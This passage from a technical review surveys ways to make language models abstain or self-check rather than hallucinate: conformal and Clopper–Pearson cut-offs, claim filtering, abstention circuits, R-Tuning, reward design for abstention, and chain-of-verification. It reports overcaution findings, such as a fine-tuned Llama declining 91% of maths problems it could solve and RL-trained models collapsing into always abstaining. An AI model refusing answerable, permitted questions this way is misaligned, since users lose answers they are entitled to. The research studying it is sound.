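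The standard correction, a union bound or Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted chance of failure by the number of cut-offs. With 20 cut-offs, a 5% chance of failure becomes 0.25% for each bound. For two errors in 100 answers, the correction raises the Clopper–Pearson bound from about 6% to just under 10%.

A developer can avoid this penalty by testing the cut-offs in a fixed order, from strict to permissive, and stopping at the first failure. Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee with the union bound but use uncorrected bounds in their experiments, citing this fixed-order approach. But their published algorithm tries every score in the calibration set as a cut-off and keeps the most permissive one that passes, even if a stricter one failed. The proof therefore does not strictly cover the experiments, although the measured error rates were mostly below the targets.

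### Answer rates under an error target

Dong and Shinnou tested CIC on seven models, using semantic entropy over ten samples per question as the signal. They split each dataset at random into equal halves, one for choosing the cut-off and one for testing it, and repeated this 100 times. The table gives results for four of the models on TriviaQA with the Clopper–Pearson bound.

| Model | Error rate with no abstention | Answer rate, 5% target | Selective risk, 5% target | Answer rate, 10% target | Selective risk, 10% target |
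|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 23.8% | 3.8% | 51.7% | 8.6% |
| Vicuna 13B | 11.6% | 56.7% | 3.7% | 89.1% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 71.6% | 4.2% | 93.7% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 62.1% | 4.0% | 99.9% | 8.8% |

Qwen2.5 14B was the most accurate model overall, but it answered fewer questions than Llama 3.1 8B at the 5% target, so its semantic entropy must have separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

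Some targets were hard or impossible to meet. Qwen2.5 3B had no acceptable cut-off for the 5% target in 34 of the 100 splits. With Hoeffding's bound, six of the seven models had no acceptable cut-off in any split. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Vicuna 13B had an error rate of 34.7% without abstention and could meet a 10% target only by declining about 87% of the questions.

More labelled data would help in some of these cases, but not when a model repeats the same error in every sample, because such errors pass even the strictest cut-off on semantic entropy. If 6% of a model's unanimous answers are wrong, no such cut-off can be expected to bring the selective risk below 6%.

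Average selective risk exceeded the 5% target in two cases, reaching 5.7% for Vicuna 7B on TriviaQA and 5.5% for Vicuna 13B on CommonsenseQA. These averages cover only the splits with an acceptable cut-off, which were 1 of 100 in the first case and 14 of 100 in the second. A cut-off that usually fails the test tends to pass when the calibration half contains unusually few errors, so selective risk in these splits is likely to be higher on the test half.

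An average error target can also let through answers that are much more likely to be wrong than the target suggests. When the target for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5% to 10%, the system accepted about 22% more of the questions. The average selective risk rose only to 9.0%, but judging from these figures, about a quarter of the newly accepted answers were wrong. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, as in the earlier example, these additional answers would add almost nothing to the score. A developer who knows the penalty for an error should therefore check the error rate near the cut-off as well as the average.

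CIC is one of several similar methods. *COIN* (2025) had already used Clopper–Pearson bounds to decide when a model should answer. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) compares such methods with a simpler policy that sets the cut-off at the median uncertainty, and so accepts about half of the answers whatever their error rate.

*When the Model Shouldn't Cite* (Rushdi, Khan and Akengin, ICML 2026) applies the same kind of bound to religious citations. Language models sometimes misquote the Qur'an and the Hadiths, the recorded sayings and deeds of Muhammad. The 2025 IslamicEval competition required systems to label every quoted passage. Rushdi and colleagues instead combined seven sets of model outputs and abstained when the outputs disagreed too much. They chose the cut-off for disagreement with a Clopper–Pearson bound corrected for the number of cut-offs considered.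 The competition's test labels are not public, so they report results on its development data, where the system labelled 56% of the passages, with 94% accuracy on those.

### Conformal abstention

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that use scores on past examples to guarantee how often a system will be right on new ones. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) used it to decide when Gemini Pro should answer. For each question, Gemini Pro gave its most probable answer and ten more sampled answers, then judged how many of the ten matched the first. The system answered if enough did.

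To choose the number of matches, they count the calibration questions that the system would answer incorrectly. If there are k such errors among n questions, the cut-off is acceptable when

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ target

The extra 1 in the numerator allows for an error on the next question. With 99 calibration questions and a 10% target, the cut-off can let through at most nine errors.

This method limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. If a system answers half of the questions and gets a fifth of those wrong, this share is 10%, but its selective risk is 20%. The share is easier to control than selective risk because a stricter cut-off can never increase it. Selective risk can rise, as it did in the ten-answer example when accepted answers fell from seven to five.

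On Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when someone could have visited a place, the researchers used 3,200 calibration questions and set a target of wrong answers on at most 10% of all questions. With match counting, the model answered about 89% of the questions and got 6.5% of all questions wrong. With token probabilities, it answered about 78% and got 8.4% of all questions wrong. Both met the target, but about 11% of the answers given with token probabilities were wrong. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the two signals performed about equally well.

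When answers are graded automatically, a bound on the error rate computed from those grades does not account for grading mistakes. On Temporal Sequences, Gemini Pro also judged whether answers matched the reference, and it made four mistakes in the 100 cases that the researchers checked by hand. They calculate that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured one. Dong and Shinnou also grade TriviaQA answers automatically, counting an answer as right if its sentence similarity to the reference is at least 0.6.

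*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the developer choose an answer rate instead of an error target. To answer 60% of questions, the system sets its cut-off near the 60th percentile of uncertainty on the calibration set. The method then estimates a minimum accuracy for the accepted answers. If the model gets 60 of 100 calibration questions right and the cut-off accepts 60 answers, 48 of them correct, the expected accuracy is 48/60, or 80%, before a small adjustment for sample size. The formula treats accuracy on the calibration set as the model's true accuracy, so the minimum can be too high if the model happens to do better on that set than it does in general.

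Xu and colleagues also propose a new signal based on MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that store much of a model's factual knowledge. It measures how strongly, and in which direction, these blocks change the representation of the text as the model produces an answer. A small classifier, trained on labelled answers, combines these measurements with the token probabilities.

They tested the method on six datasets of questions about facts, science, common sense and school mathematics. With Gemma 3 4B, the new signal had an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.86, compared with 0.44 to 0.75 for semantic entropy. The new signal had an advantage in this comparison because the other signals did not have a classifier trained in the same way. Across answer rates from 10% to 90%, the researchers report an average accuracy of 75.0% on accepted answers, the highest of the methods they compared. The methods gave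 similar results at high answer rates, because a system that answers almost every question is about as accurate as the model itself.

### Removing claims from long answers

If one of the 20 claims in a biography is wrong, withholding the whole biography would also withhold 19 correct claims. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a system that splits an answer into claims, gives each a confidence score and deletes those below a cut-off. If it deletes every claim, it abstains completely. The same idea can be used to make an answer less specific. For example, a model that is unsure whether Abraham Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky, can still say that he was born in Kentucky.

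To choose the cut-off, the developer first finds the safe point for each calibration answer, meaning the lowest confidence level above which all of its claims are correct. Suppose nine answers have safe points of 0.05, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90, and the developer wants 80% of filtered answers to contain no errors. The developer uses the eighth-lowest value, 0.70, as the cut-off and keeps only claims that score above it.

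This works because, if the next answer comes from the same source as the first nine, its safe point is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are ranked. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case a cut-off of 0.70 removes all of the answer's errors. In general, for n calibration answers and a permitted failure rate α, the method uses the safe point with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

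Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on answers from GPT-4, counting an answer as correct only if it contained no false claims. The share of correct answers rose from 30% to 80% on FActScore, a set of requests for biographies. It rose from 78% to 93% on Natural Questions and from 75% to 95% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. In each case, the filtered answers kept most of their original claims.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) explains that the original method counts an output as factual if each remaining claim follows from the reference. This works well for a biography, where most facts stand alone. In a mathematical solution, deleting one step can leave the later steps correct but impossible to follow.

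A single cut-off may also delete many correct claims about a famous person while leaving errors about an obscure one. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts for this by estimating a typical safe cut-off for each kind of prompt and dividing the claim scores by it before applying a common cut-off. The filter can then be stricter on subjects where the model tends to make more errors.

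### What the guarantees cover

All these guarantees concern averages over questions like those in the calibration set. With its correction for multiple cut-offs and δ = 0.05, CIC will either report failure or choose a cut-off whose long-run selective risk is within the target in at least 95% of calibration samples. An unlucky sample can still produce a bad cut-off, which the system will then use for every question until someone recalibrates. The basic conformal guarantees average over both the calibration sample and the next question, so they don't ensure that any particular cut-off is safe.

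None of the methods gives a probability for an individual answer. Suppose a medical system answers 1,000 questions, 900 about general health and 100 about drug doses. If 4% of the general health answers and 50% of the dose answers are wrong, there are 86 errors, a selective risk of 8.6%. The system meets a 10% target, but a patient who asks about a dose has only a 50% chance of getting a right answer. The developer could calibrate the dose questions separately, but would need enough labelled examples of them.

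The guarantees also depend on exchangeability, which means that the calibration questions and new questions could be shuffled together without changing their statistical pattern. If dose questions grew to half of the medical system's answers, its selective risk would rise to 27% even if the model and cut-off stayed the same. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), a study of systems that answer from retrieved documents, lists other changes that can break the assumption, such as differently phrased questions or a new model. After such a change, the developer has to label a new set of answers and recalculate the cut-off.

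## Instructing and training models to abstain

The cut-offs described so far apply to an answer the model has already written. A developer can also try to make the model decline to answer, either by telling it that it may do so or by changing its training. Both approaches have to overcome the model's strong tendency to guess. When OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

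### Rare facts and the errors of a base model

OpenAI's researchers trace part of this tendency to pretraining. Their argument concerns the base model, meaning the model after pretraining and before any further training. It links the task of writing valid statements to an easier one: sorting statements into valid and invalid, given an equal mix of real training examples and random errors. Any language model can do the sorting if it labels a statement valid whenever it assigns it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. A model that sorts badly must also write badly:

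error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The term δ measures a kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements it would label valid and their total probability in the training distribution. If both terms are negligible and the model mislabels 10% of statements, at least 20% of what it writes will be wrong.

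Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only guess whether a date is right for a person whose birthday it never saw. To estimate how common such gaps are, the researchers count the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all, which is the idea behind Good–Turing estimation. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

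The argument assumes error-free training data. Mistakes in real data would raise the error rate, so the floor is conservative. The argument also assumes that the facts have no learnable pattern and that δ is small, as the researchers expect after pretraining. If δ can be large, the floor disappears. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that recites an error-free training set, but both are poor models of language in general.

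Later training can therefore take a model below the floor. The researchers attribute the remaining guessing to tests that give no credit for abstaining, because developers who tune models to such tests reward guesses.

### Early and late components inside the model

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their three datasets included questions with no definitive answer and questions whose supporting passage was missing.

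The researchers calculated a margin by taking the model's highest score for a first token that begins an ordinary answer and subtracting its highest score for one that begins an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive margin indicates that the model is about to answer. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, so the models had some information about which questions they could not answer. But on average, 27% of the unanswerable questions had a positive margin.

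The margin is roughly a sum of contributions from attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks. To find the contributions that matter, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to every component. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then applied pressure to open all the gates and, in a separate run, to close them all. They classed components as favouring an answer if their gates stayed open under pressure to close, and as favouring abstention if their gates stayed closed under pressure to open. In the median model, 5.2% of components fell into one of these groups.

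The components that favour answering tend to act earlier than those that favour abstaining. Counting from the first layer, they outnumbered the others by more than two to one about two-thirds of the way through the layers, but the totals were nearly equal by the last layers. Even when a model ended up abstaining, its margin in favour of answering kept rising until about 80% of the way through, then fell sharply. On this account, a model answers an unanswerable question because the later push towards abstaining is too weak to reverse the earlier build-up.

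The interventions support part of this account. Strengthening the abstention components up to threefold reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it also raised abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Removing the components that favour answering turned abstentions into answers much more often than the reverse (31.7% versus 3.4%), which is the opposite of the expected effect.

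A likely reason is that the method labels a component by how its contribution differs between answerable and unanswerable questions, not by how strongly it promotes answering overall. The "answering" components also seem to help the model distinguish the two kinds of question, so a simple contest between early answering and late abstention is an incomplete explanation.

A small classifier using the components' contributions made the right decision on 81.4% of questions, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin, and it cut abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 12.7%. Like other probes, it needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals.

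Nguyen and colleagues studied only failures to abstain on unanswerable inputs. The errors in OpenAI's rare-facts argument, such as giving the wrong birthday for an obscure person, occur on questions that do have answers, so the circuit does not explain them.

### Telling a model that it may abstain

The simplest remedy is to offer abstention as a choice. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested this on two sets of about 1,000 multiple-choice medical questions. They prepared four versions of each question: the original, the original with an option to abstain, the original with its most important clue removed by GPT-4.1-mini, and a version with both changes. The models ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.1.

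The researchers measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which finds how many answer options a set must include to contain the right one 90% of the time. For most models, adding the abstention option enlarged these sets more than removing the clue did. Model size, worked examples in the prompt and step-by-step reasoning had little effect on abstention, and turning on the "thinking" mode of Qwen models slightly reduced it. GPT-4.1 differed from the usual pattern in some settings, where its accuracy and measured uncertainty rose together.

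The test's design accounts for part of the abstention option's advantage, because a model without the option cannot abstain and the extra option can enter the set and make it larger. The prompt may have reduced abstention, since models were told that only one option was correct and that they should do their best to select it.

A check by human annotators gives a better idea of how much the option to abstain helped. The annotators judged that a clinician would have declined to answer 38 of 49 questions with the key clue removed. The Qwen models in this check abstained on seven questions, and the annotators agreed with five. The models rarely abstained without good reason, but they answered 33 of the 38 questions they should have declined.

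A direct instruction worked much better in a small test by Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, which also added a gate outside the model. The gate uses three signals, each between 0 and 1: agreement among three sampled answers (A), the similarity of the answer when the question is reworded (P), and the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied context (C). It calculates

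S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

and blocks the answer if S is above 0.55. Hintsanen tested the gate on 50 items, ten of each kind: answerable questions, unanswerable questions, questions with conflicting sources, questions with related but insufficient context, and unanswerable questions that demanded a confident reply. The table shows the share of items on which each system either answered correctly or rightly abstained.

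| Set-up | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither instruction nor gate | 50% | 62% | 70% |
| Gate only | 76% | 80% | 82% |
| Instruction only | 94% | 98% | 98% |
| Instruction and gate | 96% | 98% | 98% |

The gate did worst on questions with conflicting sources. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini picked one source, gave the same answer repeatedly and used words from the context, so the gate let through 70% of their answers to these questions. The instruction prevented all of those errors, but it made each model decline one of the ten answerable questions. The combined system withholds an answer if either the model declines or the gate blocks it, so it declined that question too.

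Hintsanen concludes that the instruction and the gate complement each other. But adding the gate to the instruction did not change the overall scores of the two GPT-4o models, and it raised GPT-3.5-turbo's by only one item in 50. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest, was the only one whose score could still improve.

A further test used 100 questions from TruthfulQA with no context. The instruction made both GPT-4o models abstain every time, but GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on only 62 questions. The gate alone blocked between 98 and 100 answers from each model. However, the test counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one, so a system that never answers would score 100%. The set-up also favoured the gate because, without context, C is 0 and an answer gets through only if A and P add up to at least 1.35 out of a possible 2. The test shows that a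 gate can enforce abstention when an older model does not follow the instruction, but it cannot detect over-abstention.

### Fine-tuning on what a model knows

Ordinary fine-tuning can encourage guessing. A developer shows the model thousands of questions with correct answers, including many answers that the model did not learn in pretraining. The model then learns to produce an answer whether or not it knows one. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, proposed an early and influential alternative, which adjusts the training examples to what the model already knows:

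1. Ask the pretrained model every question in the training set.
2. Compare its answers with the correct ones. Put the questions it gets right in a "sure" group and the rest in an "unsure" group.
3. After each correct answer, add the question "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" and the reply "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on the group.
4. Fine-tune the model on these examples in the usual way.

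After the trained model answers a new question, the system adds the same follow-up question and checks the model's probability for each of the two replies. A variant replaces the answers in the "unsure" group with an expression of uncertainty, so the model learns to abstain rather than answer with a warning.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues compared R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning on three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They scored the models by average precision, which is higher when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. R-Tuning did better in 10 of 12 comparisons, half of which used subjects absent from training. The gains varied widely. For LLaMA 13B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, average precision rose from 51.9% to 68.9% on familiar subjects. On facts from ParaRel, a dataset about relations between entities, it rose only from 94.0% to 94.4%.

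The labels are a rough guide to knowledge because random guessing on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, so some lucky guesses end up in the "sure" group. The researchers also tried a version that sorts questions without using the correct answers. It samples ten answers to each question, computes their entropy and labels the half of the questions with higher entropy "unsure". This version generally had higher average precision than the original.

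Another weakness is that the labels describe the model before fine-tuning. The original method trains the model on the correct answer to every "unsure" question. If the model learns that answer, the label is out of date, but training still teaches it to say that it is unsure. The developer could relabel the questions after each round of training, but this would take considerable computation. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) sampled 256 responses per question to decide which questions its model could not answer.

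Wei and colleagues also found that training a model to abstain can make it abstain on questions it could answer. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved web pages, using the variant of R-Tuning that replaces answers with "I don't know". On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model solved 83.0% and abstained on 0.7%. After R-Tuning, it solved 2.4% and abstained on 91.3%.

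### Rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

Reinforcement learning grades answers that the model writes during training, so it does not need a fixed list of what the model knows. The model writes several responses to each question, and a grader gives each one a reward. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more probable and the others less so. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the strength of this push is

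advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

TruthRL gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose two of four responses to a question are wrong and two are abstentions. The group's mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each abstention has an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. Training on these advantages makes the model more likely to abstain on this question.

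A binary reward, which gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else, would give all four responses −1, so the model would learn nothing from them. If one of the responses were right, the binary reward would discourage abstentions as strongly as wrong answers.

The reward for abstaining, a, implies a confidence threshold like the one in the previous section. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. Answering therefore pays only if

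p > (1 + a)/2

With a = 0, the model should answer when it has more than a 50% chance of being right. Raising a to 0.5 increases that threshold to 75%.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with three values of a. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two smaller models on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, and added "I Don't Know" as a fifth option. The last three columns show shares of all questions.

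| Model and test | Abstention reward | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, CRAG | −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| | 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| | 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |
| Granite 3.3 2B, MedMCQA | −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0.0% |
| | −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% |
| | 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% |
| | 0.3 | 65% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
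| Qwen3 4B, MedMCQA | −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0.0% |
| | −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| | 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| | 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

Before training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 48.8% of the CRAG questions correctly and 43.5% incorrectly. Training with a binary reward raised the share of correct answers to 60.3%, but 39.5% were still wrong and the model almost never abstained. With the a = 0 reward, the model answered slightly fewer questions correctly than with the binary reward, but the share of wrong answers fell by about half, to 19.4%.

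Wei and colleagues conclude that the best reward for abstaining is 0. Their measure is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so it also values abstentions at 0. If it subtracted two points for each wrong answer instead of one, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score slightly higher, with 18.9 points against 17.8. The best reward, like the best cut-off, therefore depends on how harmful errors are.

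Jha and colleagues used only about 100 test questions, so the MedMCQA figures could easily be off by 10 percentage points, but chance can't explain the large changes.

### Collapse into always or never abstaining

Granite went from almost never abstaining to always abstaining as the reward rose from −0.25 to 0.3. Its 46.8% accuracy when it had to answer suggests why. If Granite could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones, each answer would have the same 46.8% chance of being right, so it would earn the most by answering everything at a threshold of 37.5% and nothing at a threshold of 50%, which is close to what happened.

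Qwen3 4B changed more gradually. It got 67.5% right when it had to answer, just above the 65% threshold for a reward of 0.3. At that reward it still answered 59% of the questions. About 18% of those answers were wrong, down from 32.5% when it answered everything, so it evidently abstained more often when its answer would have been wrong.

A model that almost never abstains may also fail to learn to, because training has too few abstentions to reward. On the mathematics problems in MATH, Granite abstained only 0.03% of the time before training. With eight responses per question, fewer than one group in 400 would include an abstention. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25, Granite did not abstain at all.

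Jha and colleagues tried to get around this by first fine-tuning Granite on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the correct answers. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5, the model abstained on 39% of the MATH problems, got 35% right and 26% wrong. The original model got 46.0% right and 54.0% wrong. When the fine-tuning instead used "I don't know" for the questions that Granite had answered incorrectly, as in R-Tuning, the result was worse, with 21.3% right and 33.7% wrong.

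Once a model abstains on nearly everything, further training does little to make it answer again. If it has a 1% chance of answering, about 92% of groups of eight responses will contain only abstentions. Every response in such a group earns the same reward, so every advantage is 0.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) gives a mathematical account of this trap. The basic problem is visible with a single question. Let q be the probability that the model answers, v the internal score that determines q, and m the average reward for answering, with abstentions earning 0. The expected reward is qm, and the push that training exerts on v is

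q(1 − q)m

At q = 0.5, the push is 0.25m. At q = 0.01, it is about 0.01m, or 25 times weaker, even if the model has since learned the answer and m is now positive.

Developers usually add a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting version. The effect of this penalty on v also fades, because it contains the same factor, q(1 − q). A penalty on changes to the model's weights would not fade this way, so analyses that substitute it for the KL penalty underestimate the risk of collapse.

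The reward for abstaining also controls the answer rate less reliably than the MedMCQA results suggest. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated TruthRL's training with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 on three models and three sets of factual questions. In eight of the nine combinations, the answer rate varied by less than five percentage points across the three rewards. In the ninth, Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, the answer rate rose from 38.2% to 45.5% as the reward for abstaining increased, the opposite of the intended effect.

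The trained models also missed the thresholds implied by their rewards. With a reward of 0.5, Qwen2.5 7B should answer only when it has at least a 75% chance of being right. On Natural Questions, it answered 47% of the questions and got only 62% of those right, so it would have received a higher total reward by never answering.

### Training for accuracy and abstaining afterwards

Zhang, Wang and colleagues ask whether models need to learn abstention at all. A model trained to abstain might make fewer errors because it declines the right questions, or because the training also improved its answers. To separate these effects, they compare systems at the same answer rate, c, and split the selective risk into parts:

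risk = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate with no abstention. G_ans is the number of errors training corrects minus the number of right answers it turns into errors, all divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong.

Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it declines 30 questions, 24 of which the original got wrong, so G_dis is 80%. On the 70 questions it answers, the trained model makes five fewer errors than the original. That leaves 40 − 24 − 5 = 11 errors and a risk of 11/70, or about 16%. Without those five corrections, the risk would be 16/70, or about 23%.

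Across the nine combinations of model and dataset, G_dis averaged 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for the original models when semantic entropy was used to decide which answers to withhold. TruthRL still had a lower risk because its answers had improved, with an average G_ans of 5.1 percentage points. The researchers conclude that abstention training differs from a strong external signal in producing better answers, not better abstentions.

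This conclusion depends on the signal used to decide which answers to withhold. When answers were withheld based on the original models' token probabilities, G_dis averaged only 59.5%, so TruthRL was much better at declining the right questions. Compared with a model that has no external signal, TruthRL mostly changes when the model abstains. In Wei and colleagues' tests without retrieved documents, training reduced Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5% on average, while right answers fell from 32.1% to 31.0%, so nearly all of the improvement came from extra abstentions.

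If better answers explain the advantage, a developer should get the same benefit by training for accuracy alone and using an external signal to decide when to abstain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call this method TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". TAPS trains with the binary reward, which makes the model answer every question, and then withholds answers whose confidence score falls below a cut-off. The developer can change the cut-off without retraining.

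The table gives the average selective risk over the nine combinations. Each row compares the systems at the answer rates of the abstention-trained models. UCPO is a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the credit for abstaining during training to prevent collapse.

| Abstention training | Its risk | Original model with semantic entropy | TAPS with semantic entropy | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
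| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, reward −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.0% | 27.0% | 25.9% |
| TruthRL, reward 0 | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, reward 0.5 | 28.1% | 31.4% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

The TruthRL results support the researchers' explanation. TruthRL's risk was 3.3 to 4.4 percentage points lower than that of the original models with semantic entropy. Accuracy training erased this advantage at rewards of −0.5 and 0.5, and reduced it to about half a point at a reward of 0. R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than the original models with semantic entropy in these tests, so they had no advantage to explain.

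The evidence that TAPS is better than TruthRL is less consistent. With a probe, TAPS had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, including all nine on Qwen3 8B. On the other two models, it had lower risk in only 8 of 18, and its average risk was 0.3 percentage points higher than TruthRL's. The probe also learns from answers marked right or wrong. With semantic entropy, which doesn't use such labels, TAPS's average advantage over TruthRL was only 0.2 points.

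All these tests used models with seven or eight billion parameters, which answered short factual questions from memory. In Wei and colleagues' CRAG tests, where models had retrieved documents, the accuracy-trained Llama model got 39.5% of the questions wrong, compared with 19.4% for TruthRL, which abstained on 24.0%. To match TruthRL at the same answer rate, an external signal such as TAPS would have to withhold about 24% of the accuracy-trained model's answers, and about 84% of those would have to be wrong.

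Accuracy training can also damage the signals that TAPS relies on. It raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points in every combination, but for Llama 3.1 8B it often substantially lowered the AUROC of token probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy. The probe held up better because the researchers trained a new one on the model's hidden states after the accuracy training. A developer who updates the model would also need to train a new probe and then choose the cut-off again.

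## Chain-of-verification and other self-checks

When a model abstains, the reader loses whatever was right in the answer. Self-checks are meant to keep more of it by having the model examine its own draft and correct or remove claims that seem wrong. Because the model consults no outside documents, it can fix only errors that it has the knowledge to recognize. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known self-check, chain-of-verification (CoVe), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*.

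### Draft, questions, answers, revision

Their main example is a request to name some politicians who were born in New York City, which ChatGPT got partly wrong. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer in the usual way. Its list begins with Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
2. The model rereads the request and the draft, and writes questions that test the draft's claims, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
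3. The model answers the questions. It places Clinton's birth in Chicago, Trump's in Queens, which is part of New York City, and Bloomberg's in Boston.
4. The model receives the draft together with these answers and writes a new version. The revised list begins with Donald Trump and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

One model carries out all four steps, each with a different prompt. In the biography experiments, the prompt for the last step describes the answers as coming "from another source", although the model wrote them itself.

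A model can correctly answer that Hillary Clinton was born in Chicago and still list her as a native of New York, probably because the two tasks require it to recall the fact in different directions. To write the list, the model has to get from a city to the people born there, and the name of a famous New York politician is a probable continuation whether or not it is right. The verification question goes from a person to a birthplace, which is how biographies usually present the fact.

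### What the model can see while it checks

A language model continues the text it is given, so it is more likely to answer that Bloomberg was born in New York if that text already says so. Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore compared four versions of the procedure, which differ mainly in what the prompt contains when the model answers a verification question.

| Version | Visible while the model answers a question |
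|---|---|
| Joint | The draft, and any earlier questions and answers |
| Two-step | All the questions and any earlier answers, but not the draft |
| Factored | That question only |
| Factor-and-revise | That question only, with a separate comparison afterwards |

The two-step version prevents the model from copying the draft, but a mistake in one answer can still influence the next. The factored version also prevents this by giving each question its own prompt.

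After the model answers the verification questions, factor-and-revise adds a prompt for each one, in which the model compares the original claim with the new answer and labels them consistent, partly consistent or inconsistent. The model then rewrites the draft from the consistent parts. The other versions have no separate comparison step, so the model has to notice any conflicts while it rewrites the draft.

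The comparison can flag correct claims as inconsistent. In one of the paper's illustrations, the draft mentions the American annexation of Texas in 1845, while the verification question asks when Texas seceded from Mexico, which was in 1836. The paper treats this as an inconsistency, but both dates are correct because they refer to different events. If a question does not exactly match the claim it checks, the model may delete something true.

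### The original experiments

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested the method on Llama 65B, an open model released in 2023. The baseline was the same model without verification. The prompts for both included a few worked examples because Llama 65B had not been trained to follow instructions.

The first test had 56 questions, such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", with answers taken from the database Wikidata. A harder set of 55 questions, based on Wikipedia categories, asked for lists of items such as Mexican animated horror films. Precision is the share of listed entries that are correct.

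| Version | Right entries per list, Wikidata | Wrong entries per list, Wikidata | Precision, Wikidata | Precision, harder lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% | 12% |
| Joint | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% | 15% |
| Two-step | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% | 21% |
| Factored | 0.38 | 0.79 | 32% | 22% |

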